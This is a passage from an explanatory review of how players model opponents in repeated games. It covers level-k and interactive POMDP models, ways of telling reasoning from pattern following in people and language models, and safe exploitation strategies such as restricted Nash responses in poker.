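Rock beats scissors and loses to paper, so it earns 0.789 − 0.111, or 0.68 points on average. Scissors earns 0.01 and paper loses 0.69. Ann should therefore show rock. At the start, before she learned Bob's level, paper and scissors were equally likely, so her best choice was scissors, which beats paper and ties with scissors.

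So far, Ann might have made the same choice using fictitious play, because Bob has shown scissors twice. But if Bob is at level 2 and keeps showing scissors, scissors will eventually become his most frequent move. He will then expect Ann to counter with rock, and will switch to paper. A player using fictitious play would still expect scissors at that point and lose by playing rock. Ann can foresee the switch because she has been tracking how Bob chooses, which stays the same even when his move changes.

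Some moves don't distinguish between levels. In the table, levels 0 and 3 both lead to rock. If Ann's own record had favored paper, levels 1 and 2 would both have led to scissors, and Bob's two moves would have left her belief at 50%. So what Ann can learn about Bob depends partly on what she has played herself. Buergi and colleagues compare their model with an alternative called ToMk, which replaces Bayes' rule with a simpler confidence score and credits only the lowest level that explains a move.

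The model of Buergi and colleagues takes little computation because Ann assumes her opponents stay at a fixed level, so each extra level needs only one more best response. She updates her beliefs about Bob but doesn't consider that he may be updating his beliefs about her. As in other level-k models, she also considers only levels below her own maximum.

### Models inside models

In a more general framework, the imagined opponent's beliefs change too. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2005) calls this framework an *interactive POMDP*. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a problem in which someone makes a series of decisions without seeing the full state of the world. The interactive version adds other players, whose minds are part of what the person can't see.

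One example is a game with two doors, with a tiger behind one and a prize behind the other. Opening the prize door earns 10 points, opening the tiger's door loses 100, and listening loses 1. A listener hears a growl from the tiger's side 85% of the time. If Ann plays alone and hears one growl from the left, opening the right-hand door would earn 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100, or −6.5 points on average, so she should listen again. A second growl from the left makes her 97% sure the tiger is there, and opening the right-hand door is then worth 6.7 points on average.

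A second player, Bob, is listening for the same tiger. Whenever either player opens a door, the tiger moves to a random side, which makes earlier growls useless. Ann may hear a door creak when Bob opens it, but not reliably. So she needs to predict when he will open a door, which depends on what he has heard.

Suppose Ann knows that Bob started with no idea where the tiger was. Both listen once, and Ann hears a growl from the left and no creak. Her belief now covers both the tiger and Bob's opinion of where it is:

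| | Bob is 85% sure of left | Bob is 85% sure of right |
|---|---|---|
| Tiger is on the left | 72% | 13% |
| Tiger is on the right | 2% | 13% |

Ann is 85% sure the tiger is on the left, and thinks there is about a 75% chance that Bob favors the left too. She can expect him to listen again, because whichever side he favors, he isn't sure enough to open a door.

This can improve her predictions considerably. In a three-move version where Ann starts knowing nothing about Bob's beliefs, she can be about 97% sure after one round of growls and silence that Bob will listen next, whereas she would put this at 80% throughout if she treated him as background noise. The better prediction earns her more points, except in a one-move game, where she has no later decision in which to use it.

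Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi define the levels from the bottom up. A level-0 player has beliefs about the tiger only and treats everyone else as noise. A level-1 player has beliefs about the tiger and about level-0 models of the other player. If Ann is at level 2, her models of Bob contain his models of her, and those treat Bob as noise. Written out, the unknown that a level-l player has to estimate is

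(state of the world, the other player's level l − 1 belief, the other player's goals and abilities)

The set of models can also include simple habits that don't depend on beliefs. For example, a player using fictitious play assumes that the opponent chooses each action with a fixed but unknown frequency.

Ann can't see Bob's beliefs or change them directly, but she can affect what he observes, for example by making a door creak. *Neural Amortized Inference for Nested Multi-agent Reasoning* (2023) notes that a player must therefore simulate how their actions may change the other player's beliefs. Influence learning approximates this calculation with one added term.

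The amount of computation needed for the full calculation grows quickly. To predict a level-1 Bob, Ann has to solve his decision problem for every model of her that he considers. At level 2, she does this for each version of Bob that she considers possible. If players consider M models at each level, a level-l player has to solve roughly M^l single-player problems. With 10 models, there are about 10 problems at level 1, 100 at level 2 and 1,000 at level 3. Each problem is hard to solve because its solution has to specify an action after every possible sequence of observations. With no limit on the nesting, Ann could only approximate the answer. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (2014) therefore uses a finite number of levels, which a computer can handle.

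### Opponents who aren't on the list

A finite cut-off leaves out opponents who reason at higher levels. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi acknowledge that their players could fail to predict a more sophisticated opponent. In the rock-paper-scissors example, if Ann considers only levels 0 to 2 and Bob is at level 3, he plays rock and she mistakes him for a beginner.

The error can be worse when no model on the list fits. Suppose Ann again considers only levels 1 and 2, but Bob keeps showing rock. Both levels give rock a probability of 0.1, so her belief stays at 50% for each. She keeps showing scissors, expecting to earn 0.35 points per round, and loses every time until she has shown scissors so often that the models' predictions change. Bayes' rule only divides probability among the listed models, so it can't reveal that all of them are wrong.

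*Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015) gives an example in which a player never corrects a wrong hypothesis about an opponent. The player wins a round by choosing the same side as the opponent, who alternates left, right, left, right. The player's only hypothesis is that the opponent alternates in the opposite order, starting with right. The player therefore chooses the wrong side in every round but always expects to win the next one.

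If the opponent follows one fixed rule, and the player's list of possible rules gives that rule a positive probability, the player's predictions eventually become accurate. The player can predict accurately without identifying the rule. For example, two opponents may behave identically until someone provokes them, so a player who never does can predict either one perfectly without knowing which it is. It is harder to say whether two players who are learning about each other can both give positive probability to the rule the other follows.

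Opponents who switch between rules cause a different problem. Suppose Bob switches between "always rock" and "always paper", and these are Ann's only two hypotheses about him. Once she has seen both moves, each hypothesis has a probability of zero and Bayes' rule gives no answer. Albrecht and colleagues consider adding the probabilities of the observed moves instead of multiplying them. This works for Bob, but it can fail against simpler opponents. If an opponent always shows rock and Ann's hypotheses are "always rock" and "rock or paper at random", each round adds 1 to the first total and 0.5 to the second. Ann's belief in the correct hypothesis stays at two thirds, whereas multiplication would bring it close to 1.

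One remedy is to include a learning model in the list. The player's belief shifts towards this model as its predictions become more accurate. But the model has to be able to learn the right kind of pattern. Against the opponent who alternates between left and right, ordinary fictitious play would find only that the two moves are equally common, so the model would have to count which move follows which.

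A player's starting probabilities can matter even when its list of hypotheses about the opponent includes the right one. Albrecht and colleagues simulated play in 78 small games with ten hypotheses, one of them correct. The player often identified the opponent within three to five rounds, but different starting probabilities could still lead to different long-run payoffs, because they led the player to open with different moves and the opponent's responses to those moves changed later play.

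A player can also watch for signs that every model on her list is wrong. If both of Ann's models give rock a probability of 0.1 and Bob shows it five times in a row, either model would produce that run only once in 100,000 attempts, so she can stop trusting both without knowing the right one. *ℵ-IPOMDP* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) adds an alarm for such signs to players with a limited number of levels, and a separate strategy to use when it goes off. These players can detect that a deeper reasoner is deceiving them without understanding how, and the threat of changing strategy deters the deception. In the two games tested, more sophisticated opponents exploited them less.

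### Revising a level in the middle of a game

In games where players take turns, they can learn about each other's levels before the first game ends. Schipper and Zhou (2024), in *Level-k Thinking in the Extensive Form*, propose a rule for this called *strong level-k*. At every point in the game, a player assumes the opponent is at the highest level below the player's own that is consistent with the moves so far.

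A small invented game shows how this works. Ann first decides whether to play. If she declines, both players get 5 points. If she accepts, Bob learns this, and then each chooses the theatre or the football without seeing the other's choice. Ann's payoff comes first:

| | Bob chooses theatre | Bob chooses football |
|---|---|---|
| Ann chooses theatre | 12, 4 | 0, 0 |
| Ann chooses football | 0, 0 | 4, 12 |

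At level 1, each player expects the other to choose at random. Ann can get 6 on average from the theatre, so she accepts and goes there, while Bob goes to the football. At level 2, Ann expects Bob to go to the football, where she would get only 4, so she declines.

Now suppose Bob is at level 3. He starts by assuming that Ann is at level 2 and will decline. When she accepts, he revises his assumption to level 1, the highest remaining level that fits her choice. He therefore expects her at the theatre and joins her there, earning 4 points.

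Some earlier models, including one by Teck-Hua Ho and Xuanming Su, update levels only between games. Under such a model, Bob would keep treating Ann as a level-2 player even after she had done something no level-2 player would do. A level-2 Ann would go to the football if she got that far, so Bob would go there too. If she had chosen the theatre, both would get nothing.

Bob's revised estimate of Ann's level may still be too low, because a level-3 Ann also accepts and goes to the theatre, where she expects a level-2 Bob to be. In this game, his prediction is right either way. In Po-Hsuan Lin and Thomas Palfrey's version of the cognitive hierarchy model, players instead keep a probability for every lower level, much as Ann did in rock-paper-scissors. Schipper and Zhou think these players will probably draw weaker conclusions from a surprising move, because they don't settle on the highest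 level that fits.

Strong level-k also has trouble with opponents who fit none of its levels. Suppose declining is worth 8 points to Ann instead of 5. She now declines at level 1 as well as at level 2, so if she accepts, neither level explains her choice to a level-3 Bob. Under Schipper and Zhou's rule, he then returns to his level-1 belief that she chooses at random, and he goes to the football. If he assumed only that Ann is rational, without starting from a fixed idea of what she expects, he could conclude that she would give up a guaranteed 8 points only if she hoped to get 12 at the theatre.

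## How can an observer tell a player who models the opponent from one who follows patterns?

Suppose Ann is the employee in the inspection game. She works one round, shirks the next two, works again, and after 150 rounds has earned a good deal. She may be modelling her employer, expecting him to relax because he has just seen her work. She may only be counting his recent inspections and betting that the pattern will continue. Or she may have no view of him at all and switch because she is bored. All three explanations lead to the same choice in many rounds, so an observer who sees only her choices can't easily tell which is right.

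A *pattern follower* predicts an opponent's next move from regularities in past moves, without modeling how the opponent decides. Fictitious play is the simplest example. Winning doesn't show that a player models the opponent, because a pattern follower also beats anyone with a steady habit. Researchers have therefore fitted competing models to players' choices, changed how deeply the opponent reasons, and broken a pattern without changing the game. They have also scanned players' brains and recorded where they look.

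### Fitting rival models to the same choices

A learning model gives each possible choice a probability before every round. To compare two models, researchers multiply the probabilities each one gave to the player's actual choices, and the model with the higher product fits better. If one model gives the actual choice a probability of 0.6 in every round and another gives it 0.5, the first model's product is 1.2 times as large after one round and about 750 billion times as large after 150.

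A model with more adjustable parameters will fit almost anything a little better, so the comparison needs a penalty. A common version is the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC:

BIC = m × ln(n) − 2 × ln(L)

Here m is the number of parameters, n the number of choices and L the product of the probabilities. A lower score is better. With 150 choices, each extra parameter adds about 5 points to the score, so including it lowers the score only if better predictions take off more than that. This matters for influence learning, which has one more parameter than fictitious play.

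Hampton, Bossaerts and O'Doherty (2008) compared models of how people play the inspection game. According to *The social brain*, influence learning explained people's choices better than either tracking the opponent's past moves or learning from one's own rewards.

Sohail and colleagues found the same for 67 people who each played 150 rounds against a program they believed was another person. When the researchers simulated players who followed the winning model, those players worked in 35% of rounds and switched choices in 48%, close to the real players' 34% and 46%.

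This second check is weaker than it looks, because someone who worked at random in 34% of rounds, with no thought for the employer, would switch in 45% of them (2 × 0.34 × 0.66). The argument therefore depends on the round-by-round comparison, where influence learning beat a model with fixed random choices by about 2.3 times the standard error of the difference. This is decent but not overwhelming evidence.

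Simulation is more useful for showing that the best-fitting model still describes a player poorly, because a comparison only ranks the candidate models. Sohail and colleagues also had language models play the game, including one from the Chinese company DeepSeek that shirked in nearly every round. Reward learning fitted its choices best, but simulated reward learners worked 66% of the time, compared with 1% for the DeepSeek model.

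The best-fitting model may also fit any one person only slightly better than its rivals. In *Preserved higher-order mentalising during strategic interactions after medial prefrontal cortex damage*, Hsieh, Konovalov and colleagues (2026) fitted four models to 122 people playing the inspection game, 49 of whom had brain injuries. Influence learning had the lowest average BIC, at 306.3, but reward learning scored 307.4 and fictitious play 308.4. A gap of 1.1 points amounts to odds of less than 2 to 1. If all 122 people follow the same rule, gaps of this size add up to strong evidence about the group, but they are weak evidence about what any particular person was doing.

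### Opponents who see the pattern follower coming

An observer can learn more by changing the opponent. In repeated rock-paper-scissors, a pattern follower who counters the opponent's favorite recent move beats a level-0 player but loses to a level-2 player, who expects that counter. A player who always reasons the same number of steps ahead does well against only one kind of opponent, so a player who does well against several kinds must be adjusting somehow.

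Buergi and colleagues had 86 people play 40-round games against programs that reasoned at level 0, 1 or 2. The players believed they were facing other people, and nobody told them how their opponents reasoned. They scored above chance against all three kinds, though by a smaller margin as the level rose. About 80% adapted successfully to every level, a much higher share than one would expect from one-shot games, where few people go beyond two steps. But these players had 40 rounds of feedback and did not have to find the right step immediately.

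The programs ran on a simplified version of the model that Buergi and colleagues were testing, which may have favored that model. However, the model also outperformed its rivals when people played one another. Across nine versions of the game, with 553 participants, it explained choices better than fictitious play, reward learning and several more complicated rules. During a game, people increasingly chose the right counter to their current opponent, and simulated players did the same only when they followed this model, in which a player updates a probability for each level.

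Sohail and colleagues, who share an author with this study, ran a similar game online with 184 people and found less adaptation overall. By their analysis, people adapted well to level 0, partly to level 1 and not at all to level 2. This analysis left out the 45% of rounds in which the fitted model put the player's belief in every level at 50% or less. A separate analysis looked at the 80 people whom the model rated as capable of answering a level-2 opponent, and estimated that their belief in the correct level was above chance by the end of the game, even against level 2. Some people therefore seem to have noticed what the level-2 opponent was doing, but not early or firmly enough to show up in the first analysis.

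The two groups also played under different conditions, and any of these differences could explain part of the gap. Buergi and colleagues recruited players from a university's participant pool and paid them for points. They arranged the moves in a circle with arrows to show which beat which, and players typically played six games. Sohail and colleagues' participants used their own devices during a two-hour session of several tasks, met each opponent once and had three seconds per move.

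Another way to test for modelling is to keep the opponents the same and change what players believe about them. In *The Social Bayesian Brain*, Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014) had people play repeated games against programs that modelled the player with different degrees of sophistication. Participants who believed they were playing each other beat the more sophisticated programs, while those who believed they were gambling as in a casino lost to them. Players who only looked for patterns should have done about equally well under either belief, so believing they faced a person seems to have changed how people used the same kind of evidence.

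### What brain data can and can't add

Brain activity also depends on whom people think they are playing. *The role of social cognition in decision making* describes an experiment in which people believed their partner was either a human or a computer choosing at random. The partner's play was identical in both cases, but the medial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the middle of the forehead, was more active when people believed the partner was human.

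Coricelli and Nagel (2009), in *Neural correlates of depth of strategic reasoning in medial prefrontal cortex*, studied that region while people played the guessing game against human and computer opponents. They distinguished low-level reasoners, who expect others to choose randomly, from high-level reasoners, who expect others to be strategic. More activity in the region was associated with high-level reasoning and with higher "strategic IQ", a measure related to winning the game.

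Brain scans are most informative when two models predict similar choices but require different calculations. An influence learner must compare the effect their last move had on the opponent with the effect they expected, which a fictitious player never does. In the inspection game, Hampton and colleagues found that activity in the posterior superior temporal sulcus, a region along the side of the brain, followed the difference between the actual and expected effects from round to round. Activity in part of the medial prefrontal cortex followed the reward that a player should expect after allowing for their influence. This is better evidence of modelling than a general increase in activity, because the activity follows quantities that only one of the models contains.

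Brain scans provide only correlational evidence, and activity in a single region doesn't show that a player is modelling anyone. Many scanning studies link theory of mind to the temporoparietal junction, an area above and behind the ear, but Buergi and colleagues point out that activity there isn't specific to thinking about minds.

They tried to do better by training a program on whole-brain activity from 48 people to estimate how much a player had just changed their belief about the opponent's level. For people whose scans were not used in training, its estimates had an average correlation of 0.82 with the changes the learning model had calculated. In a new sample of 47 people, the correlation was 0.67. The program did much worse when it used only the regions usually associated with social thinking, and the temporoparietal junction alone was not enough.

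These correlations are impressive, but the learning model calculated those changes from the players' choices, so the scans show that something in the brain varies with the model's calculations without independently measuring what a player believes. Buergi and colleagues suggest that such a signature could one day distinguish people who model others from people who mimic it, although this experiment didn't compare such groups. The program also identified the number of steps a player was using only 43% of the time during feedback, when guessing would have been right 33% of the time.

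Studies also disagree about where in the brain the calculations take place. *Neural Mechanisms of Belief Inference during Cooperative Games* used a version of the deer-hunting game with a computer partner whose depth of reasoning varied. Activity in the medial prefrontal cortex tracked players' uncertainty about the partner's strategy, while activity in a region further to the side tracked the depth of reasoning. In Buergi and colleagues' game, changes in belief were associated with activity in the temporoparietal junction and the insula, among other regions.

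Brain injuries can show whether a player needs a particular region to model an opponent. Hsieh and colleagues compared 33 people with damage to the medial prefrontal cortex with 73 healthy people and 16 people whose injuries were elsewhere. All three groups earned about the same in the inspection game and gave similar weight to their influence on the opponent. The people with medial prefrontal damage also reported trying to influence the other player. They took longer to choose, and in the fitted model this was because they waited for more evidence.

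So a region that is reliably active when healthy people think about an opponent may not be necessary for this kind of play, though other areas may have learned to compensate. This conclusion also assumes that influence learning was measured well, which the small BIC gaps leave in some doubt. Players with a larger influence weight did earn more, which supports the measure, although the researchers had designed the employer to reward influence play. The right temporoparietal junction, by contrast, seems to matter. Hsieh and colleagues cite a 2017 experiment in which magnetic stimulation of that region affected influence learning in the same game.

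### Where players look

An easier way to observe someone's reasoning is to track their eyes as they read a table of payoffs. If Ann never looks at Bob's payoffs, she can't be working out what he wants to do. If she looks at them before comparing her own, she is at least collecting the information a strategic reasoner needs.

*Visual Attention and Strategic Sophistication in the Strategic Environment Effect* applies this idea to a version of the guessing game with a payoff table. The experimenters count two kinds of eye movement. In a vertical movement, a player compares their own choices against one fixed choice by the opponent, which is how one finds a best response. In a horizontal movement, the player keeps one of their own choices fixed and looks through the opponent's options, which the experimenters treat as a sign of forming a belief. They also measure how long the player looks at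 the best responses.

One experiment compares games in which players do better by moving in the same direction as the opponent with games in which they do better by moving in the opposite direction. The experimenters hypothesize that people think harder in the second kind and therefore choose closer to equilibrium. Two people might name the same number in both games, one after scanning the opponent's options and the other after looking at a single column. Only their eye movements would distinguish them.

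Eye tracking also can't show how a player used the numbers they looked at. A level-1 player expects the opponent to choose at random, and so needs only their own payoffs. Ignoring the opponent's payoffs therefore doesn't prove that a player has no belief about the opponent. Eye tracking is of little use for studying a language model, which receives the whole table as text.

### Language models in the inspection game

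Language models are trained on a lot of text about famous games, so a good answer may come from memory. Repeated play against an opponent who reacts is harder to memorise. Between August and October 2025, Sohail and colleagues collected 2,099 runs of language models playing their two games and compared them with the play of the 251 people already described.

In the inspection game, some models received an extra instruction to predict the employer's move before choosing. The table shows average earnings per round, out of a possible 50, and the best-fitting learning model.

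| Player | Ordinary instructions | Asked to predict first |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2, no learning model | 22.4, influence learning |
| DeepSeek | 18.0, reward learning | 25.1, fictitious play |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5, reward learning | 27.8, influence learning |
| GPT-5 | 26.6, influence learning | not tested |
| People | about 27, influence learning | not tested |

Without the extra instruction, GPT-5 did about as well as people. The instruction helped every model that received it, but better predictions of the employer may explain the improvement only for GPT-4.1, which predicted the employer's moves better than chance. DeepSeek's predictions were no better than chance, and Gemini's were significantly worse than chance.

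Gemini earned more anyway, so something other than accurate prediction must have helped. Perhaps the instruction just led it to vary its moves. Across the groups of models and people, those that switched more often tended to earn more, and an employer learns to inspect a model that always shirks. Gemini's results are also a reason for caution about model fitting, because its choices look like those of a player who models the employer, but its stated predictions show that any such model was inaccurate.

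### Language models against deeper opponents

Sohail and colleagues tested GPT-5 and DeepSeek in rock-paper-scissors. They replaced the usual move names with the letters J, Q and Z because language models tend to favor some of the names. GPT-5 adapted to opponents at all three levels and scored above the human average against each. It was the only player whose scores rose as the opponents became more sophisticated. DeepSeek adapted well to level 0 opponents but only partly to level 1. Asking it to predict first didn't raise its overall score.

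The comparison with people isn't quite fair. The language models saw a list of the last ten rounds before every move, while people had to remember them. GPT-5 had no time limit and could reason at length. Each run of a model faced only one kind of opponent, while people faced several in turn and had to drop what they had learned about one when the next arrived. Sohail and colleagues acknowledge that giving people the same list, or the models the same limits, would make a stronger test.

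It is also unclear what GPT-5 was doing. A different learning model, ToMk, fitted its choices better than the one by Buergi and colleagues once the comparison took complexity into account. More importantly, the programs followed fixed rules. A level-1 program counters whatever its opponent has played most often lately, so a player who can see ten rounds could notice that the program tends to beat the player's usual move. That pattern is more complicated than a favorite move, but a player could exploit it without attributing beliefs to the program.

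### Breaking the pattern

Liu, Li and colleagues (*Recursive Reasoning or Statistical Extrapolation?*, 2026) tried to separate pattern following from reasoning by rearranging the same rounds in different orders. In each round, fifty copies of a language model decide whether to join a project. A copy that joins receives its own private value plus 0.25 points for every participant, and pays a price that all the copies can see. If the private values run from 0 to 49 and the price is 34.99, the 20 copies with values of 30 or more join in equilibrium. The copy with a value of 30 gains 30 + 5 − 34.99 = 0.01 points, while the copy with a value of 29 would lose 0.74 points if it joined as the twenty-first participant.

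This calculation doesn't use earlier prices. Liu and colleagues therefore expected a copy that works out what the others will do to be equally accurate whatever order the prices come in, and a copy that extends trends to do worse when prices jump about. In a second version, each participant adds 0.75 points instead of 0.25, so misjudging the others has worse consequences.

The table shows how far GPT-5 typically was from the equilibrium number of participants.

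| Order of prices | 0.25 points, no history | 0.25 points, three rounds of history | 0.75 points, three rounds of history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 6.2 | 0.8 | 5.6 |
| Falling | 9.0 | 2.1 | 6.4 |
| Jumping, with growing swings | 17.2 | 3.3 | 8.8 |
| Jumping, with shrinking swings | 15.9 | 7.3 | 14.2 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the benefit of seeing past prices largely disappears without a trend, and that GPT-5 is mostly extending trends. The table supports a weaker claim. History helped most when prices rose or fell steadily, but it also cut the error a lot when they jumped with growing swings. It failed to help only when the swings shrank, and GPT-5 then did no better than when it saw each price on its own, where the typical error was 6.7 in the first version and 14.0 in the second. A second model, Qwen3-Plus, showed similar tendencies with larger errors.

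In the first column, the error ranged from 6.2 to 17.2 across price orders, although the order shouldn't matter when a copy can't see any history. GPT-5 can't have caused this variation by extending a trend it couldn't see. The variation also makes the other differences between orders harder to interpret.

Using the equilibrium as the standard is also a problem, because the other copies weren't playing it. Without history, GPT-5 expected too many participants at high prices and too few at low ones. A strategic reasoner that sees the other copies make such mistakes should allow for them and depart from equilibrium itself, but Liu and colleagues would count that as an error. Their benchmark therefore measures something closer to problem solving. A clever pattern follower could also pass the test by plotting past participation against past prices and reading off the next value, whatever order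 the prices came in.

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, varied what players knew about when a public goods game would end. In this game, four players can each put tokens into a shared pot. Every token pays 0.4 to each of them, so a selfish player contributes nothing. People usually start by contributing about half their tokens and give less as the rounds go on. Contributions from Qwen 2.5 models, a family of older and mostly small models, stayed flat or rose. The models contributed more when the game had no fixed end, but they didn't stop contributing when told which round was the last. This looks more like recalling how such games usually go than reasoning about this one.

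### Telling a model the opponent's level, or showing it

Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, built four games in which opponents at levels 0 to 9 each choose a different number, so the choice identifies the level. One is a modified 11–20 game with requests from 50 to 70, where the large bonus goes to a player who asks for exactly 2 less than the other. A model that subtracts 1 because it remembers the published game gives the wrong answer. In another game, for five players in a ring, players at successive levels choose 20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15 and so on, so subtracting 3 each time fails after the fourth number.

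The four models tested were Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Qwen 3.6 27B and Gemma 4 31B. In one condition, the model read a description of how deeply its opponent reasoned. In the other, it saw only 30 of the opponent's past moves, with some random errors mixed in. The table shows the lowest and highest rates at which the four models chose the correct number, using the cleanest of three sets of past moves.

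| Game | Told the level | Shown past moves |
|---|---|---|
| Modified 11–20 | 49–91% | 81–91% |
| Five-player ring | 41–87% | 55–66% |
| Auction in which losers also pay | 54–93% | 10–18% |
| Dividing 20 points | 49–88% | 1–3% |

The low figures in the middle column all come from Claude Sonnet 4.6, which usually stopped one level short when the opponent was above level 4, although the steps it did take were correct. When the models knew the opponent's level, they could follow chains of reasoning far longer than people normally manage.

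Zhang and Sarkar attribute the results in the right-hand column to difficulty inferring the opponent's level from its play. In the points game, though, the cause may be how they score replies. Each player demands between 1 and 20 points. If the demands add up to 20 or less, both players get what they asked for. Otherwise, the player who demanded less gets 80% of their demand, and the other gets nothing. A level-3 opponent demands 17, so Zhang and Sarkar count 16 as the only correct reply.

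But under the rule for generating past moves, this opponent demands 17 only about 44% of the time and usually asks for less in the remaining rounds. Against that mixture, a demand of 16 earns about 5.7 points on average and a demand of 13 earns about 9.4, so a model that chose the best response to the moves it saw would be marked wrong. This problem doesn't arise in the modified 11–20 game, where accuracy was high, because a level-3 opponent makes its usual request about 95% of the time.

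That game has the opposite weakness, because a model can succeed by following a pattern. It can identify the usual request and subtract 2 without reasoning about what the opponent believes.

The models' written reasoning gives another clue. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 40% of the time when it wrote that the opponent was thinking about Claude's own choice, and 19% of the time otherwise. For DeepSeek v4 Pro, the figures were 21% and 10%. Yet Claude wrote this in only 6% of its answers and DeepSeek in 66%, and Claude was slightly more accurate overall. Such statements may also be more common in games or rounds that are easier anyway. Zhang and Sarkar cite evidence that models' written reasoning can leave out what determined an answer, so they measure only whether the reasoning and the choice agree.

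### Why the designs disagree

GPT-5 looks like an excellent judge of opponents in Sohail and colleagues' experiment but a mere follower of trends in Liu and colleagues'. The two experiments reward different abilities. The first rewards beating a program that reacts to the player's own moves, so the player can gain points by finding any regularity in those reactions. The second measures how far a model's play is from an equilibrium that the other copies of GPT-5 weren't playing, so learning their actual habits can worsen the model's result. Zhang and Sarkar's models had a different task again, which was to hit one exact number against opponents whose past moves were fixed in advance.

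A sharper test for both people and language models would use opponents whose recent moves look the same but whose next moves differ because they reason to different depths. A pattern follower would have to treat these opponents alike. The rock-paper-scissors programs come closest to this test, but only in the rounds where a level-2 opponent abandons its favorite move.

The results for particular models also go out of date quickly. Sohail and colleagues used the first release of GPT-5, from August 2025, and Liu and colleagues' paper of September 2026 still relied on GPT-5. Zhang and Sarkar's August 2026 paper covers the newest models among the three papers, but developers have since released stronger ones. The weaknesses in the studies' designs will remain as models improve, since a better model would still score badly for demanding 13 points instead of 16.

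## When does predicting an opponent pay, and how deep is it worth going?

A player who can predict an opponent still has to decide whether to act on the prediction. *Exploiting* an opponent means departing from equilibrium play to earn more from their predictable behaviour. But a player who does this usually becomes predictable too.

### What a good counter-move puts at risk

Suppose Bob is the earlier player who shows rock half the time and the other two signs a quarter of the time each. Ann earns 0.25 points a round by always showing paper, and 0 by playing the equilibrium.

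Playing paper should earn her 25 points over 100 rounds, but Bob can see what she is doing. If he switches to scissors, she loses a point per round until she notices, and each of those losses cancels the gain from four earlier rounds.

Ann could try to anticipate the switch. Let x be the probability she assigns to Bob having switched to scissors. Paper earns 0.25 × (1 − x) − x, or 0.25 − 1.25x. Rock breaks even against Bob's old habit and beats scissors, so it earns x. Rock becomes the better choice once x passes one ninth, so Ann should give up paper well before she is convinced that Bob has switched. But Bob may anticipate this and play paper himself, and only the equilibrium mixture protects her whatever he does.

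*Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs* (2024) works out the exact tradeoff between exploiting a correct prediction and limiting the damage from a wrong one in matching pennies. Ann predicts which side Bob will show and follows her prediction with probability λ, tossing a fair coin the rest of the time. If she is right, she earns λ on average, 1 − λ less than the point she could have won. If she is wrong, she loses λ on average, which leaves her 1 + λ short of the point a correct prediction could have earned. The two shortfalls always add up to 2, and no other strategy can lower one without raising the other.

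### Betting that a model is mostly right

Games with more moves can offer a better tradeoff between exploiting an opponent and risking being exploited. In *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007) proposed a compromise for a player who has a model of the opponent but doesn't fully trust it, as when the opponent is a poker program whose designer might have changed it since the last match.

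Ann assumes that Bob follows her model of him with probability p, and otherwise plays whatever would hurt her most. Her strategy in the equilibrium of this modified game is called a *restricted Nash response*. It is a best response to the model when p is 1 and ordinary equilibrium play when p is 0.

In the rock-paper-scissors example, the calculation is short enough to do by hand:

| Value of p | Ann's strategy | Average per round if Bob keeps his habit | Worst possible average per round |
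|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2/3 | Each sign equally often | 0 | 0 |
| Between 2/3 and 8/9 | Paper 2/3, rock 1/3 | 0.17 | −0.33 |
| Above 8/9 | Always paper | 0.25 | −1 |

When p is below two thirds, the rocks Bob plays out of habit make up less than a third of all his moves. He can even out his play in the remaining rounds, which leaves Ann nothing to exploit. In the middle row, she gets two thirds of the available profit for one third of the risk, because the occasional rock protects her against scissors. Playing paper in a third of the rounds and the equilibrium in the rest would have carried the same risk but earned her only 0.08.

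Johanson and colleagues prove that no strategy with an equal or better worst case earns more against the opponent model than the restricted Nash response.

They tested the idea on two-player Texas hold'em, in which each player has two private cards, shares five with the opponent and bets in several rounds. They measured winnings in thousandths of a small bet per hand. On this scale, a player who always folds loses 750.

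The researchers modeled each of seven poker programs by counting its choices, typically over five million hands. For each model, they calculated a best response and a restricted Nash response, setting p so that the restricted response's worst possible loss was about 100. The table compares what each kind of response won against its target with what a program that played close to equilibrium against everyone won.

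| Opponent | Best response | Restricted Nash response | Near-equilibrium program |
|---|---|---|---|
| A60 | 2,170 | 582 | 93 |
| A80 | 1,048 | 293 | 41 |
| PsOpti6 | 330 | 234 | 123 |
| PsOpti4 | 137 | 85 | 36 |
| S2298 | 33 | 31 | 17 |

The best responses did badly against opponents they weren't designed for. The one designed for A60 lost at least 305 to every other opponent. A60 was a failed experiment with enormous weaknesses, but it beat all six best responses designed for other programs.

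A modest restriction made the responses far more robust to a wrong model, but a player still needed the right model to benefit from using one. Against the seven opponents it was not designed for, each restricted response earned less on average than the near-equilibrium program did against the same seven. The response to A60, for example, averaged about 7, while the near-equilibrium program averaged about 51.

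Johanson and colleagues therefore gave a program four restricted responses and let it learn during the match which to use. It chose with a rule called UCB1, which Hernandez-Leal and colleagues describe as optimism in the face of uncertainty. At hand t, the program picks the response j with the highest value of

r̄ⱼ + √(2 ln t / nⱼ)

Here r̄ⱼ is the average reward from response j so far, and nⱼ is the number of times the program has used it. The second term favors responses the program has rarely tried. In matches of 1,000 hands, this program won more than the near-equilibrium program against two competition entrants that weren't used to build the responses. A program that chose among four ordinary best responses did poorly against them. So a player can profit from models of other players when facing a stranger, if the counter-strategies target common weaknesses and the player can drop one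 that isn't working.

### Exploiting someone with their own mistakes

A restricted Nash response can still lose money. According to *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (2023), Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2015 that a player can exploit an opponent without accepting any expected loss compared with equilibrium play when the opponent makes a particular kind of mistake, which they called a *gift*. An earlier paper had conjectured that exploitation without such a loss was impossible.

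A gift is a choice that earns an opponent less than they could have got against equilibrium play. For example, if rock-paper-scissors had a fourth sign, a pen, which tied with itself and lost a point to each of the others, the equilibrium would be unchanged, since nobody would have a reason to show the pen. If Bob shows it anyway, Ann wins a point without risk. She can then risk that point to try to exploit him. If she plays paper with certainty in the next round and loses, she is back at 0, which is what equilibrium play would have earned her on average against a competent opponent.

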